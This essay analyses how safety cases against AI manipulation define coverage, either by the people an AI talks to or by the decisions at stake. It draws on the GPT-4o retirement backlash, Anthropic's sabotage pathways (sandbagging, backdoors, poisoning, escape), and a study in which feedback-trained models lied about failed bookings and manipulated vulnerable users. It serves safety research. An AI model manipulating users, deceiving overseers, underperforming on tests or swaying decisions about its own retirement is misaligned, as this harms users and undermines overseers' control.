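# Should a safety case against AI manipulation be defined by the decisions at stake or by the people the AI talks to?

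## What does a non-manipulation safety case claim, and what is its coverage?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that deploying a system in a given setting keeps risk below a stated level. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants since the 1960s, and later wrote them for railways and oil platforms. A non-manipulation safety case addresses the risk that an AI system influences people in ways that lead to serious harm. Its author has to state what the case protects. One option is to list the groups of people who talk to the system, usually developers, overseers and users, and argue for each group separately. Another is to list important decisions, such as the release of a new model, and argue that the system does not manipulate any of them, either directly or through other people. The two options differ in coverage when the system influences a decision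 indirectly, through someone else.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-4o shows how that can happen. In August 2025 the company launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. A Reddit user wrote that GPT-4o had helped them through "some of the darkest periods of my life", and according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* the post drew 10,000 upvotes. Within days Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would bring the model back. OpenAI (2026) explained that some paying users had wanted more time to move their work to a new model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It said their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

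There may have been no manipulation here for a safety case to rule out, since customers liked a product, complained when it went, and the company listened. Or perhaps the safety case should have ruled out manipulation of the Reddit user, if the model's warmth had built a dependence that the user would not have chosen. A third possibility is that it should have ruled out manipulation of Altman, because GPT-4o's effect on users helped to change a decision about its own future, even if Altman never discussed its retirement with it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead people to oppose its withdrawal. None of these accounts shows that GPT-4o was trying to stay in service, but a system that was trying could also influence the decision through its users.

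### Safety cases in industry and in AI

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil followed after the Piper Alpha explosion, the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham crash, and most recently high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Regulators had previously checked whether operators followed set rules. Under the newer approach, the regulator sets a safety goal, and the operator chooses how to meet it and uses the safety case to show that the chosen means are good enough.

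Safety cases have a mixed record. After the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in 2006, a review showed how a safety case can become mere paperwork. Habli and colleagues concede that industries adopt the method because it seems sensible, without conclusive evidence that it works.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four components. The objectives state how safe is safe enough. In the paper's example, risk becomes unacceptable once the yearly probability of the system causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people reaches one in ten million. The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, the evidence supports the arguments, and the scope gives the conditions under which the safety case holds, such as who has access to the model. The developer carries the burden of proof, so reviewers assume the system is unsafe until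 the argument convinces them.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but have dropped much of the practice behind it. In established industries, a safety case covers a system from early design to decommissioning, whereas most AI proposals justify only the decision to deploy an existing model. This matters for manipulation because people also decide how to train a model and when to retire it, and an AI system could influence those decisions too.

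### A small claim tree

Safety cases usually take the form of a tree. In the notation of Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, a claim is a statement about the world. Evidence, such as a test result or an expert's opinion, supports a claim directly. An argument is the step that connects a claim to its evidence or to the narrower claims below it. The top claim is too broad to test, so the developer keeps breaking it down until evidence can bear on each piece. An invented example for a public chatbot:

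- Top claim: over the next year, the chatbot will not cause serious harm by manipulating people.
  - Staff: in its exchanges with the developer's staff, the chatbot will not manipulate anyone into a seriously harmful act. Evidence: trials with staff volunteers.
  - Overseers: the same for the auditors and officials who examine the chatbot. Evidence: trials in which it answers auditors' questions about its own test results.
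  - Users: the same for the public. Evidence: trials with paid participants, and a sample of real conversations.

Goemans and colleagues use the term "decomposition" for splitting the top claim into three. Inferring that the public will resist because paid participants did is "substitution", in which the developer replaces the claim of interest with a similar one that is easier to test. A substitution holds only if the trial resembles real use, and a participant who talks to the chatbot for an hour is a poor stand-in for someone who has confided in it every night for a year. Safety engineers call a specific doubt like this a defeater, and a good safety case includes a list of its defeaters and a response to each.

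### What counts as manipulation

Every branch of the tree uses the word "manipulate". *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) presents a safety case framework for this hazard and divides manipulation into three types. Incentives, such as bribes or blackmail, change what it is rational for the target to do. Persuasion changes the target's beliefs or values, either by giving reasons that look valid or by exploiting social, emotional and cognitive biases. Deception creates a false belief by stating something false or omitting contrary evidence. A single attempt often combines these types.

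Dassanayake and colleagues focus on a company's own employees. Their definition, extended to other people, is that an AI system manipulates a person when it uses incentives, persuasion or deception to sway that person's decision towards an outcome that serves the system's goals and harms the person or the organisation they act for.

Not everyone would accept this definition, because it counts sound, honest reasons and open bargaining as manipulation whenever the outcome fits the description. In ordinary speech, manipulation involves something underhand. The definition also assumes that the system has goals, so it may not cover a model that wins loyalty only because its training rewarded warmth. Its breadth is useful for a safety case, though, because the developer can count a harmful message without first deciding whether it was an argument or a trick.

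### Inability and trustworthiness

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments that can support a branch of the tree into types. One type, the inability argument, is that the AI could not manipulate successfully even if it tried. To build one, a red team (testers who play the attacker) lists strategies that could lead to the harm and designs proxy tasks such that a system that fails them could not carry out the strategies. The developer then trains the system to succeed at the tasks, and the system must still fail. The developer also has to argue that this training drew out whatever ability the system had, that the system will not gain the ability during deployment, and that the red team was about as inventive as real attackers would be.

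For manipulation, the tests need human participants. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest, as an example of a passing mark, 99 per cent confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1 per cent of the time on each task. Even if the model never succeeded, the developer would need about 4,600 independent trials per task, because a model with a 0.1 per cent success rate would still have about a 1 per cent chance of failing that many in a row. An indirect version, which costs less to run, shows that the model lacks some ability that manipulation requires, such as strategic planning or a grasp of what other people believe and want. Dassanayake and colleagues consider it weaker, because it assumes that nobody has overlooked a way to manipulate without that ability. Either version fails if the model underperforms on purpose, which would itself deceive the testers.

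In 2025 they judged that inability arguments were enough for the models of that time. The GPT-4o episode is a reason for caution even with those models, because people campaigned publicly on behalf of a model released in 2024 that showed no sign of trying to get them to do so.

A trustworthiness argument is an argument that the AI would not try to manipulate even if it could succeed. The developer observes the system in many circumstances, identifies a property that would rule out the harm (such as following the developer's rules), and argues that the property will persist in deployment. Clymer and colleagues see two main threats to the claim that it will persist. Real conditions may differ from test conditions, and a rare input may trigger behaviour that the tests missed. A system that behaves well only while it waits for a better opportunity would also pass the tests. Dassanayake and colleagues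 discuss staged temptations, in which the system seems to have a chance to misbehave, and records of how training discouraged deception. They call the current methods largely insufficient.

A third kind, the control argument, relies on safeguards around the system. For much more powerful AI, Clymer and colleagues add a fourth kind, deference, which relies on assurances from AI advisers that have already earned trust.

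### The claim that the list is complete

However good the evidence on each branch, the top claim does not follow from the three branches alone, because the chatbot might cause serious harm by manipulating someone outside the three groups. According to *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), whenever an argument runs over a list, the developer needs evidence that the list is complete and that the claim holds for the whole if it holds for each item. Engineers write these conditions as side-claims, which are extra premises attached to that step of the argument.

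Some elementary probability locates the gap. Let H be the event that manipulation by the chatbot causes serious harm within the year. Let M₁, M₂ and M₃ be the events that the chatbot, in direct exchanges, manipulates a member of staff, an overseer or a user into a seriously harmful act. Let R be serious harm from its manipulation by any other route. Then:

P(H) ≤ P(M₁) + P(M₂) + P(M₃) + P(R)

The branches limit the first three terms, and those limits already add up, so three risks of one in ten million could total three in ten million. No branch limits P(R), which covers people missing from the list and acts that are harmless individually but harmful together. A developer who leaves out the side-claim in effect assumes that P(R) is zero.

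The diagrams in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) often omit side-claims "for conciseness", with the warning that a real application would have to state and justify them. Goemans and colleagues do include a claim that their breakdown of risks is adequate, but they place it outside the scope of their template.

Omitting the claim that the list is complete can make confidence in a safety case look much higher than it should be. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examined a seven-component fragment of a cyber-security case and found that 95 per cent confidence in the whole required 99.3 per cent confidence in each component. Suppose a developer achieves that, but the completeness of the list is an unstated eighth component that deserves 80 per cent confidence. If the components are independent, as the paper assumed, confidence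 in the whole drops to about 76 per cent.

The evidence for completeness is mostly that people looked for other routes and found none, so writing the side-claim down does not settle it. Clymer and colleagues cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's worry that safety arguments often omit important threats and that reviewers may not notice. They propose having outside experts write an opposing "risk case". Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence has already reviewed and rejected risk cases, and they leave open who should decide which hazards go on the list.

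### Coverage by partner and coverage by decision

The coverage of a safety case is the set of people, decisions and harms for which the developer claims that manipulation will not succeed. Coverage differs from scope, because a case can have a wide scope, with any member of the public talking to the system about anything, but narrow coverage, such as only harm to the person in the conversation.

A conversational partner is a person who exchanges messages with the AI system or reads its output directly. An intermediary is a conversational partner who passes the system's influence on to someone else, knowingly or not. A protected decision is one that the safety case names as a decision the AI must not manipulate. A path is a chain from the AI's output, through one or more people, records or systems, to a protected decision. The Reddit user was a conversational partner of GPT-4o and may have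 become an intermediary by posting. If OpenAI had protected the decision to retire GPT-4o, one path would have run from the model's replies, through the user and the post, to Altman.

Coverage by partner means listing the groups of people the AI interacts with and making a separate argument for each, as in the chatbot tree. Suppose GPT-4o had cultivated its users' attachment in order to stay in service. The claim about users could still be true, because complaining on Reddit is not a seriously harmful act. The claim about staff could also be true, because GPT-4o need not have said anything to them about its retirement. The claim about overseers could be true because they played no part. All three claims could therefore hold even though the system had changed a decision about its own retirement.

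A defender of coverage by partner can answer by strengthening the claim about users to rule out all manipulation of them, however slight, which blocks the path at its first step. This is logically sound, but the developer would then have to rule out influence too small to show up in any single conversation, across an enormous number of conversations.

Coverage by decision means listing important decisions and arguing that the AI manipulates none of them through any chain of people. If GPT-4o's retirement date had been on the list, OpenAI would have worked backwards from it, asking who decides, what they read, and which of the people who wrote it had been talking to the model. OpenAI would soon have found the Reddit post. It would also have found the usage figures, a record through which the model could influence the decision. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o,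 some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that Altman had promised to watch how many people used GPT-4o when deciding when to retire it.

Finding a path from an AI to a decision does not show that the AI manipulated anyone. Some of the users who objected needed time to move their creative work, and a company that excluded their complaints to keep its decisions free of AI influence would be deciding badly. Coverage by decision also has a completeness problem, since the developer has to show that it has listed every important decision and found every path to those decisions. OpenAI could have protected the retirement date of GPT-4o and still overlooked the design of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which the same feedback shaped.

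## Do published safety cases list people or decisions?

The published documents closest to a non-manipulation safety case differ in what they list. Dassanayake and colleagues list people, namely the employees of one company. Anthropic lists routes to catastrophe, one of which concerns government decisions. The European Union's code of practice names large populations and high-stakes decision-makers, while Google DeepMind refers to high-stakes contexts. OpenAI removed persuasion from its main risk framework in 2025. None of these lists names a developer's own decision to release or retire a model, although some are broad enough to include it.

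### Employees of the developer

Dassanayake and colleagues consider only misaligned AI systems working inside the company that built them. A misaligned system pursues a goal contrary to those of its developers or users. They expect developers to use new models internally first, in settings where employees still make the final decisions. A system that cannot break through the company's technical security might instead persuade someone who has the access it needs.

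The paper's example of a top claim concerns weight exfiltration, the copying of the numbers that make up a model to a computer outside the company's control. It sets the acceptable risk at one in a million per year. The suggested passing mark for each test task, a success rate below 0.1 per cent, cannot support that claim by itself. Suppose a model that barely passes approaches 1,000 employees once each in a year. If the attempts are independent, it has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The test results alone would support the claim only if the model made no more than one attempt every thousand years. A developer could close the gap by showing that the test tasks are much easier than stealing the weights, or that other safeguards would stop nearly every attempt. The risk limit and the passing mark are only illustrations, but a real safety case would need that extra step.

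The framework allows for intermediaries inside the company. In one scenario, an AI system earns credibility through useful safety research and gradually wins over a network of employees, who sincerely argue for giving it more access. In another, it persuades employees that it deserves moral consideration and that its restrictions are incompatible with this, and they argue on its behalf in good faith. These employees could sway a colleague who has never discussed the matter with the system.

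The paper discusses people outside the company only as evidence. Dassanayake and colleagues cite an experiment in which models trained on user feedback learned to manipulate vulnerable users into giving good ratings, and they take this as a sign that models will manipulate when it benefits them. Their safety case does not extend to those users, and their proposed monitors watch conversations between the model and employees, so neither would cover a customer's conversation with the same model.

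The word "employees" also leaves it unclear whether contractors are included, and a developer may have many of them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure in a different area of safety, but the number in its headline illustrates how many conversations an AI can have with people who are neither staff nor customers.

An appendix to the framework lists manipulation techniques, which helps a developer check that it has considered every way to manipulate an employee. The list doesn't help the developer decide whether employees are the only people worth considering. Dassanayake and colleagues don't claim that they are, and they state that their scope is narrow. Leaving out other people would be a gap only if a developer presented the result as its whole case on manipulation.

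### Anthropic's eight pathways

Anthropic's risk reports cover more than manipulation. The first was a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's own models as of summer 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). According to the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, Anthropic judged the risk from internal and external use of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to be very low but not negligible, and argued that this would also hold for future models within a specified range.

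The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) defines sabotage more fully. A model commits sabotage when it has powerful access within an organisation and uses that access to exploit, manipulate or tamper with the organisation's systems or decision-making, in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe. Anthropic assesses eight pathways:

- diffuse sandbagging, or deliberately weak work, across safety research
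- targeted sabotage of particular safety research
- backdoors in code that could help future misaligned models
- poisoned training data for future models
- escape, after which the model operates by itself
- a lasting rogue deployment, in which the model runs inside the developer without authorisation
- sabotage of research at other well-resourced AI developers
- sabotage of decisions within major governments.

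Most of these pathways describe something a model might do to research, code, data or its own weights. A model could use manipulation in nearly all of them. For example, it might escape by exploiting a software flaw or by talking an engineer into helping. Only the pathway on governments refers to decisions in its title.

That pathway comes closest to defining coverage by decision. A minister may never open Claude and still act on a briefing that an adviser drafted with it. If the draft distorted the minister's decision, the harm would belong on this pathway, whoever had used Claude. But Anthropic's definition of sabotage limits the pathway to cases where the model has access within the organisation. Citizens who talk to Claude at home and then press their representatives to change a law could influence the same minister without the model having any access to the government.

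"Decisions within major governments" is also a broad category, ranging from software contracts to declarations of war. To trace influence on them, a developer would have to choose particular decisions and find out who prepares them. Anthropic expects major governments to make substantial use of Claude Opus 4.6, the model at the centre of the February report. But it is poorly placed to trace the model's influence on their decisions because, as it acknowledges, it knows less about how others use the model than about its own use.

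Anthropic's main protections against sabotage are internal monitoring, security controls and audits that look for dangerous goals in the model. Audits provide some evidence about the model wherever it runs, and Anthropic separately assessed Claude Gov, its variant for government customers. But monitoring inside Anthropic cannot show what happened to a draft in a ministry. In place of that monitoring, a safety case for government use must rely on evidence about the model's dispositions or on checks within the government itself.

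Anthropic follows the eight pathways with about a page on others. In the introduction, it says that it concentrates on a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks and does not claim to list every risk. It gives priority to versions of the sabotage threat that could make a global catastrophe much more likely, for example by half or more. By that standard, it is reasonable to leave out a decision like the retirement of GPT-4o, because keeping a popular chatbot for another six months does not endanger the world. But the same kind of public pressure could affect a decision to release or keep a much more dangerous model, and none of the eight titles mentions such a decision.

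### Anthropic's August 2026 report

In April, Anthropic published an intermediate document, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the model Claude Mythos Preview. It again contained a section on specific pathways. Three days later, Anthropic revised two sections to make clear that some paragraphs concerned only risks from failures similar to those it had found in that model, not all future alignment risks. A reader could easily have taken the original wording as a much broader assurance.

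The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) kept the eight pathways but changed the argument around them. The assessments of individual pathways fill about two pages, down from about ten in February. The main argument consists of eight numbered claims, most of them about the model's abilities and dispositions. Anthropic also raised its overall rating for this threat from very low to low, as The Next Web reported.

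The most important addition, for the question of coverage, is Claim 7, "Threat modeling is sufficient". It is the side-claim that the chatbot's claim tree lacked. In simplified notation, Anthropic divides the expected catastrophic harm from misalignment, T, into three parts:

T = C + U + E

C is harm from naturally arising misalignment that follows one of the eight pathways. U is harm from naturally arising misalignment that takes any other route. E is harm from misalignment that a person or an AI system deliberately engineers. In effect, Claim 7 is that U is low, and Claim 8 is that E is low. Like P(R) for the chatbot, U shows exactly where the argument depends on the list of pathways being complete.

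Anthropic's support for Claim 7 is thin by comparison. It says that it has thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe, that the eight pathways are the plausible ones it found, and that each is either unlikely or would probably be stopped by a safeguard in time. The last point is relevant to C but gives no reason to think that U is small.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disputes Claim 7. He considers its list of eight threats useful and plausible but denies that ruling them out rules out the rest. A developer that designs its safeguards with eight threats in mind should expect them to perform well against those eight, so their success is little evidence that they would stop a ninth. The list would be better evidence if it worked like a held-out test set, which is kept back while a system is being built and used only to check it afterwards. For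 example, one team could design the safeguards while another separately wrote the threats.

thezvi also has an example of a threat that fits the list badly. In 2026 a series of failures at OpenAI led to an AI hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On his account the harm was mostly incidental, and included damage to OpenAI's training pipeline. The August threat model excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes. In February, by contrast, Anthropic had counted "more innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations among the possible causes of sabotage.

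The exclusion could matter for attachment that a model builds without any plan, although Anthropic's new definition of misalignment does not require a plan. The definition covers any computation that influences the model's output and that a reasonable, fully informed person would consider unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. Each affectionate reply to a lonely user might fall outside that definition, even if a million such replies led to a campaign to keep the model in service. Anthropic can in principle add up the expected harm from every computation, but thezvi doubts that anyone knows how.

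Claim 1, which several of the other claims depend on, is that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, which Anthropic defines as the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence the company would notice. The claim is clearly relevant to theft of the weights, since a thief has to avoid detection. But influence through users may not need concealment at all, as when GPT-4o's users campaigned in public.

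Anthropic also separates pervasive misalignment, which appears across a wide range of inputs, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in narrower conditions. It is less confident that the harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment is low. thezvi suggests that one such condition might be when the model has a lot to gain. For example, a model might give balanced advice on everything except its own replacement, and a broad audit with few questions about replacement could miss the bias. A list of decisions would therefore help even a developer that cares mainly about the model's dispositions, because auditors could use it to choose which subjects to test.

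In August, Anthropic made a separate claim about external use. It judged catastrophic harm from external use to be unlikely compared with harm from internal use, and somewhat likely to be mitigated effectively. It reasoned that outsiders probably use the models less, and more conservatively, in the settings that matter. That is plausible for work such as writing critical code with little supervision, but much less convincing for influence on opinion, because most conversations are with the public and a user needs no special access to post a complaint.

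For most threats from internal use, Anthropic argues that a model trying to cause harm would probably try repeatedly, that some attempts would occur where Anthropic monitors, and that Anthropic would detect at least one and act in time. thezvi objects that models in one Anthropic evaluation had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and that Anthropic noticed only during a later review. Messages that encourage loyalty would be even harder to catch because they look like ordinary kindness.

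Anthropic also excludes future models from the August assessment, although it considers how misalignment in present models could spread to later ones. This scope is narrower than that of the 2025 pilot, which extended its conclusion to some future models. The restriction makes the claim easier to defend, but if present users change the next model's design by innocent means, as GPT-4o's users did with GPT-5.1, another report would have to cover the risks from that model.

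The August report contains one direct path from the model to a decision about the model, because Anthropic included Claude's review of the risk assessment. As thezvi notes, the review raised a concern about whether the alignment tests could still be trusted. Anthropic published the review under Claude's name, so readers can discount it. But if the risk assessment affects which models Anthropic continues to use, Claude is talking to the people who make that decision, and a safety case built on decisions would have to list that decision.

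### METR's reviews

An outside reviewer with enough access can test a list by looking for what its author missed. For the February sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy and other materials. METR (2026) reviewed two versions, dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the later one. In its second review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, but that further analysis would improve some parts.

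Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August report on a smaller scale. They call their work, which METR published in October as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, "relatively lightweight". They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not have the wider access that Anthropic has since announced for independent evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's comments without altering its conclusions.

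Under those terms, reviewers can test the reasoning behind Claim 7 and propose pathways of their own, but they cannot search records of how people use Claude for pathways that nobody has thought of. Jurkovic and colleagues expect the terms of future reviews to be different.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and focused on the risk of rogue deployment. A model that stays where its developer put it while users campaign on its behalf does not count as a rogue deployment.

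### DeepMind, the EU and OpenAI on manipulation

Three other documents address manipulation by name. They set rules for managing risk and are not safety cases, but their definitions influence what a developer will try to show in a safety case.

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets critical capability levels, which are thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. A model reaches the level for manipulation if, over the course of its interactions with people, it can systematically and substantially change their beliefs and behaviour in identified high-stakes contexts, making severe harm more likely. DeepMind treats this as a misuse risk, in which a person uses the model's ability to cause harm.

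This is a list of contexts, which DeepMind is left to identify. An election or a financial crisis could qualify, and in theory so could the weeks before a new model's release. But the phrase about interactions with the model limits the definition to the people the model talks to. If users change their minds in conversation and then change an executive's mind by protesting, the threshold covers only the change in the users, which may be too small in each of them to count as substantial.

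The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires every signatory with a model in the most capable class to assess four named systemic risks, including harmful manipulation. The Code describes this risk as strategically distorting human behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

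The Code therefore lists people, but it defines one group by the importance of their decisions. This wording fits GPT-4o fairly well, because the model's users were a large population and Altman was arguably a high-stakes decision-maker. The word "targeting" is a problem, however, because a model that tries to please each user separately may not target the population as a whole, and it need not target an executive whom it never mentions. The wording could also miss a small circle of advisers, who are neither a large population nor, strictly, the people who decide.

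The Code relies on a procedure for completeness. Signatories must run a structured process to identify risks beyond the four named ones, and must develop scenarios for each risk they identify. A developer can include a scenario in which users pass the AI's influence on to a decision-maker, but the definition doesn't require it.

OpenAI has moved away from treating persuasion as a catastrophic risk. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, made persuasion one of four tracked categories and graded models by how strongly they could change people's beliefs and actions. Under that version, OpenAI rated GPT-4o a medium persuasion risk in 2024 after measuring how its text and audio shifted participants' opinions on political topics. Such a test would not have revealed users' attachment to GPT-4o, which later led OpenAI to bring the model back.

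OpenAI removed the persuasion category from its framework in April 2025, explaining that persuasion did not meet the criteria for severe harm and that many of the problems called for society-wide solutions. It continued to prohibit political manipulation with its products, investigate influence operations and study its models' emotional effects on users. These measures may well catch serious abuse, but they do not require OpenAI to argue, before it releases a model, that any particular group or decision is safe from manipulation.

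### The documents compared

| Document | What it lists | What falls outside | How it supports completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dassanayake and colleagues, July 2025 | People: employees of the developer | Users, officials and the wider public; contractors are unclear | Restricts its scope openly; catalogues techniques, not groups of people |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Mostly harmful acts, with one pathway on government decisions | Influence without access inside an organisation | Concentrates on salient risks and adds a section on other pathways |
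| Anthropic, August 2026 | The same eight pathways | Honest mistakes and risks from future models | States completeness as Claim 7, supported mainly by careful searching |
| Google DeepMind's framework, September 2025 | Contexts: high-stakes settings that DeepMind identifies | People whom the influence reaches without interacting with the model | Leaves the contexts to be identified |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | People: large populations and high-stakes decision-makers | Small groups of intermediaries; influence without targeting | Requires a process for finding further risks and scenarios |
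| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | None for persuasion | Persuasion as a tracked risk | Makes no completeness claim for persuasion; relies on other policies |

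## How can influence on users reach training, deployment and policy decisions?

An AI system can influence a decision through its users in at least three ways. Users rate its answers, and the developer trains later versions on the ratings. Users protest when the developer withdraws the system. And users vote, sign petitions and join campaigns after talking to it.

| Path | What the AI does | What the user does | What reaches the decision-maker | The decision |
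|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Gives answers that please | Clicks thumbs-up | A reward signal and test results | How to train a model, and whether to launch it |
| Deployment | Becomes a companion or a working tool | Complains, cancels or keeps using it | Posts, petitions, lost revenue and usage figures | Whether to keep a model in service |
| Policy | Argues for a position or a cause | Signs, donates, votes or campaigns | Signatures, polls and letters | What the law or a public body does |

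Influence on users has reached training in one case, which OpenAI has described in detail, and deployment in another, which happened in public. On policy, researchers have shown that chatbots can get people to sign petitions, but they have not traced that influence to a change in law. Nothing in either OpenAI case indicates that the model was trying to affect the decision.

### Training: ratings become a reward

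Developers train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning. They give the model a prompt, score its answer with one or more reward signals, and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. If one of those signals comes from users' ratings, a user who clicks thumbs-up helps decide how the next version will behave, though they are probably thinking only about the answer on the screen.

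In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to please users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. As well as flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

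OpenAI had a chance to catch this before launch. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but nobody had explicitly asked the testers to look for it, and none of the tests a model had to pass covered it. The automated tests looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave a small number of users the new version and compared ratings, preferences and usage patterns. OpenAI had to choose between a few testers' impressions and these favourable results, and it launched the update because the users who had tried it seemed to like it.

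The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had used users' approval twice, as a reward during training and as evidence in the A/B test. This made the A/B test a weak check, because a model trained to earn thumbs-up should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers are good. The testers' judgment was more independent, but OpenAI overruled them. It has since committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or personality, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results look good.

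A claim that GPT-4o had not manipulated OpenAI's staff in conversation would not have helped here, because the staff who approved the launch relied on ratings from people whom the model had pleased. Developers still should not ignore users, since OpenAI withdrew the update partly in response to their feedback.

OpenAI changed several things at once, so its account does not establish how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. The account also does not suggest that GPT-4o had the goal of getting the update launched. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more common even if the model has no information about who scores them or how the scores are used.

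### Can training on ratings produce manipulation?

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model would learn worse ways to win good ratings than flattery. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, and trained it over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models simulated the users. The conversations covered therapy-style talk, travel bookings, advice on risky choices and politics, and started from about 128,000 prompts.

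Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model learned to tell users that a booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed. In the therapy conversations, it learned to encourage simulated users who wanted to take drugs, steal or hurt someone, because they rewarded encouragement.

Most real people would not reward a therapist for harmful encouragement, so Williams and colleagues ran a version in which only 2 per cent of the therapy users responded well to it. The model learned to identify those users from cues about their character, such as gullibility or dependence on the chatbot, and gave nearly everyone else sensible advice. It scored the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training.

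This is a problem for the claim about users in a safety case defined by the people the AI talks to. If 2 per cent of users are vulnerable, a trial with 100 randomly chosen participants would include about two of them, and an average over all 100 would hide what happened to those two. Even a small share can matter to a developer. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week in spring 2025, and 2 per cent of that is 10 million. However, Williams and colleagues chose the 2 per cent figure for their experiment and did not estimate how many real users are vulnerable in this way.

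The study also tested two remedies. Adding ordinary safety examples had little effect on the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when they made up as much as three-quarters of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, so those scores overstated how much safer the model had become. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of their trips instead, which is harder to spot.

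The model's written reasoning gives some evidence about whether it was manipulating people on purpose. When Williams and colleagues let it reason in writing before it answered, it nearly always justified the harmful answer by appealing to the user's well-being, and it was quite often willing to deceive users for their supposed good. In a few cases it stated a harmful motive outright. The researchers treat this evidence with caution, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its answer.

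The most suspicious reading of the model's behaviour is that it aimed to win the user's approval. The training covered only one or two exchanges at a time, so it did not reward the model for shaping its developer's later decisions. In trials with longer conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. The experiment therefore supports the first half of the training path, from the model's answer to a distorted rating, but gives no evidence that a model would distort ratings to control what its successor is like.

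The other obvious limitation is the lack of real users. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied real users in *Who's in Charge?*. They used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 by "disempowerment potential", their term for the risk that a conversation will distort a user's beliefs, or lead the user to make value judgements that are not really their own or act against their values.

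Severe cases were rare. The most common severe type, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. In some of these, Claude confirmed that the user was a prophet or the target of a surveillance plot. At the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 such conversations each day.

Sharma and colleagues studied users' ratings in a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. For all three types of disempowerment potential, conversations rated moderate or severe received a larger share of thumbs-up than rated conversations in general.

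The result changed when the text contained signs that the harm had happened. Users who had adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs-up than average, but users who had acted or judged against their own values gave far fewer, probably because many of them had come to regret it. Some, for example, wished they hadn't sent a message that Claude wrote for them. Developers can therefore learn from ratings about harms that users notice, but a user who still holds the false belief has no reason to complain about it and may well be grateful.

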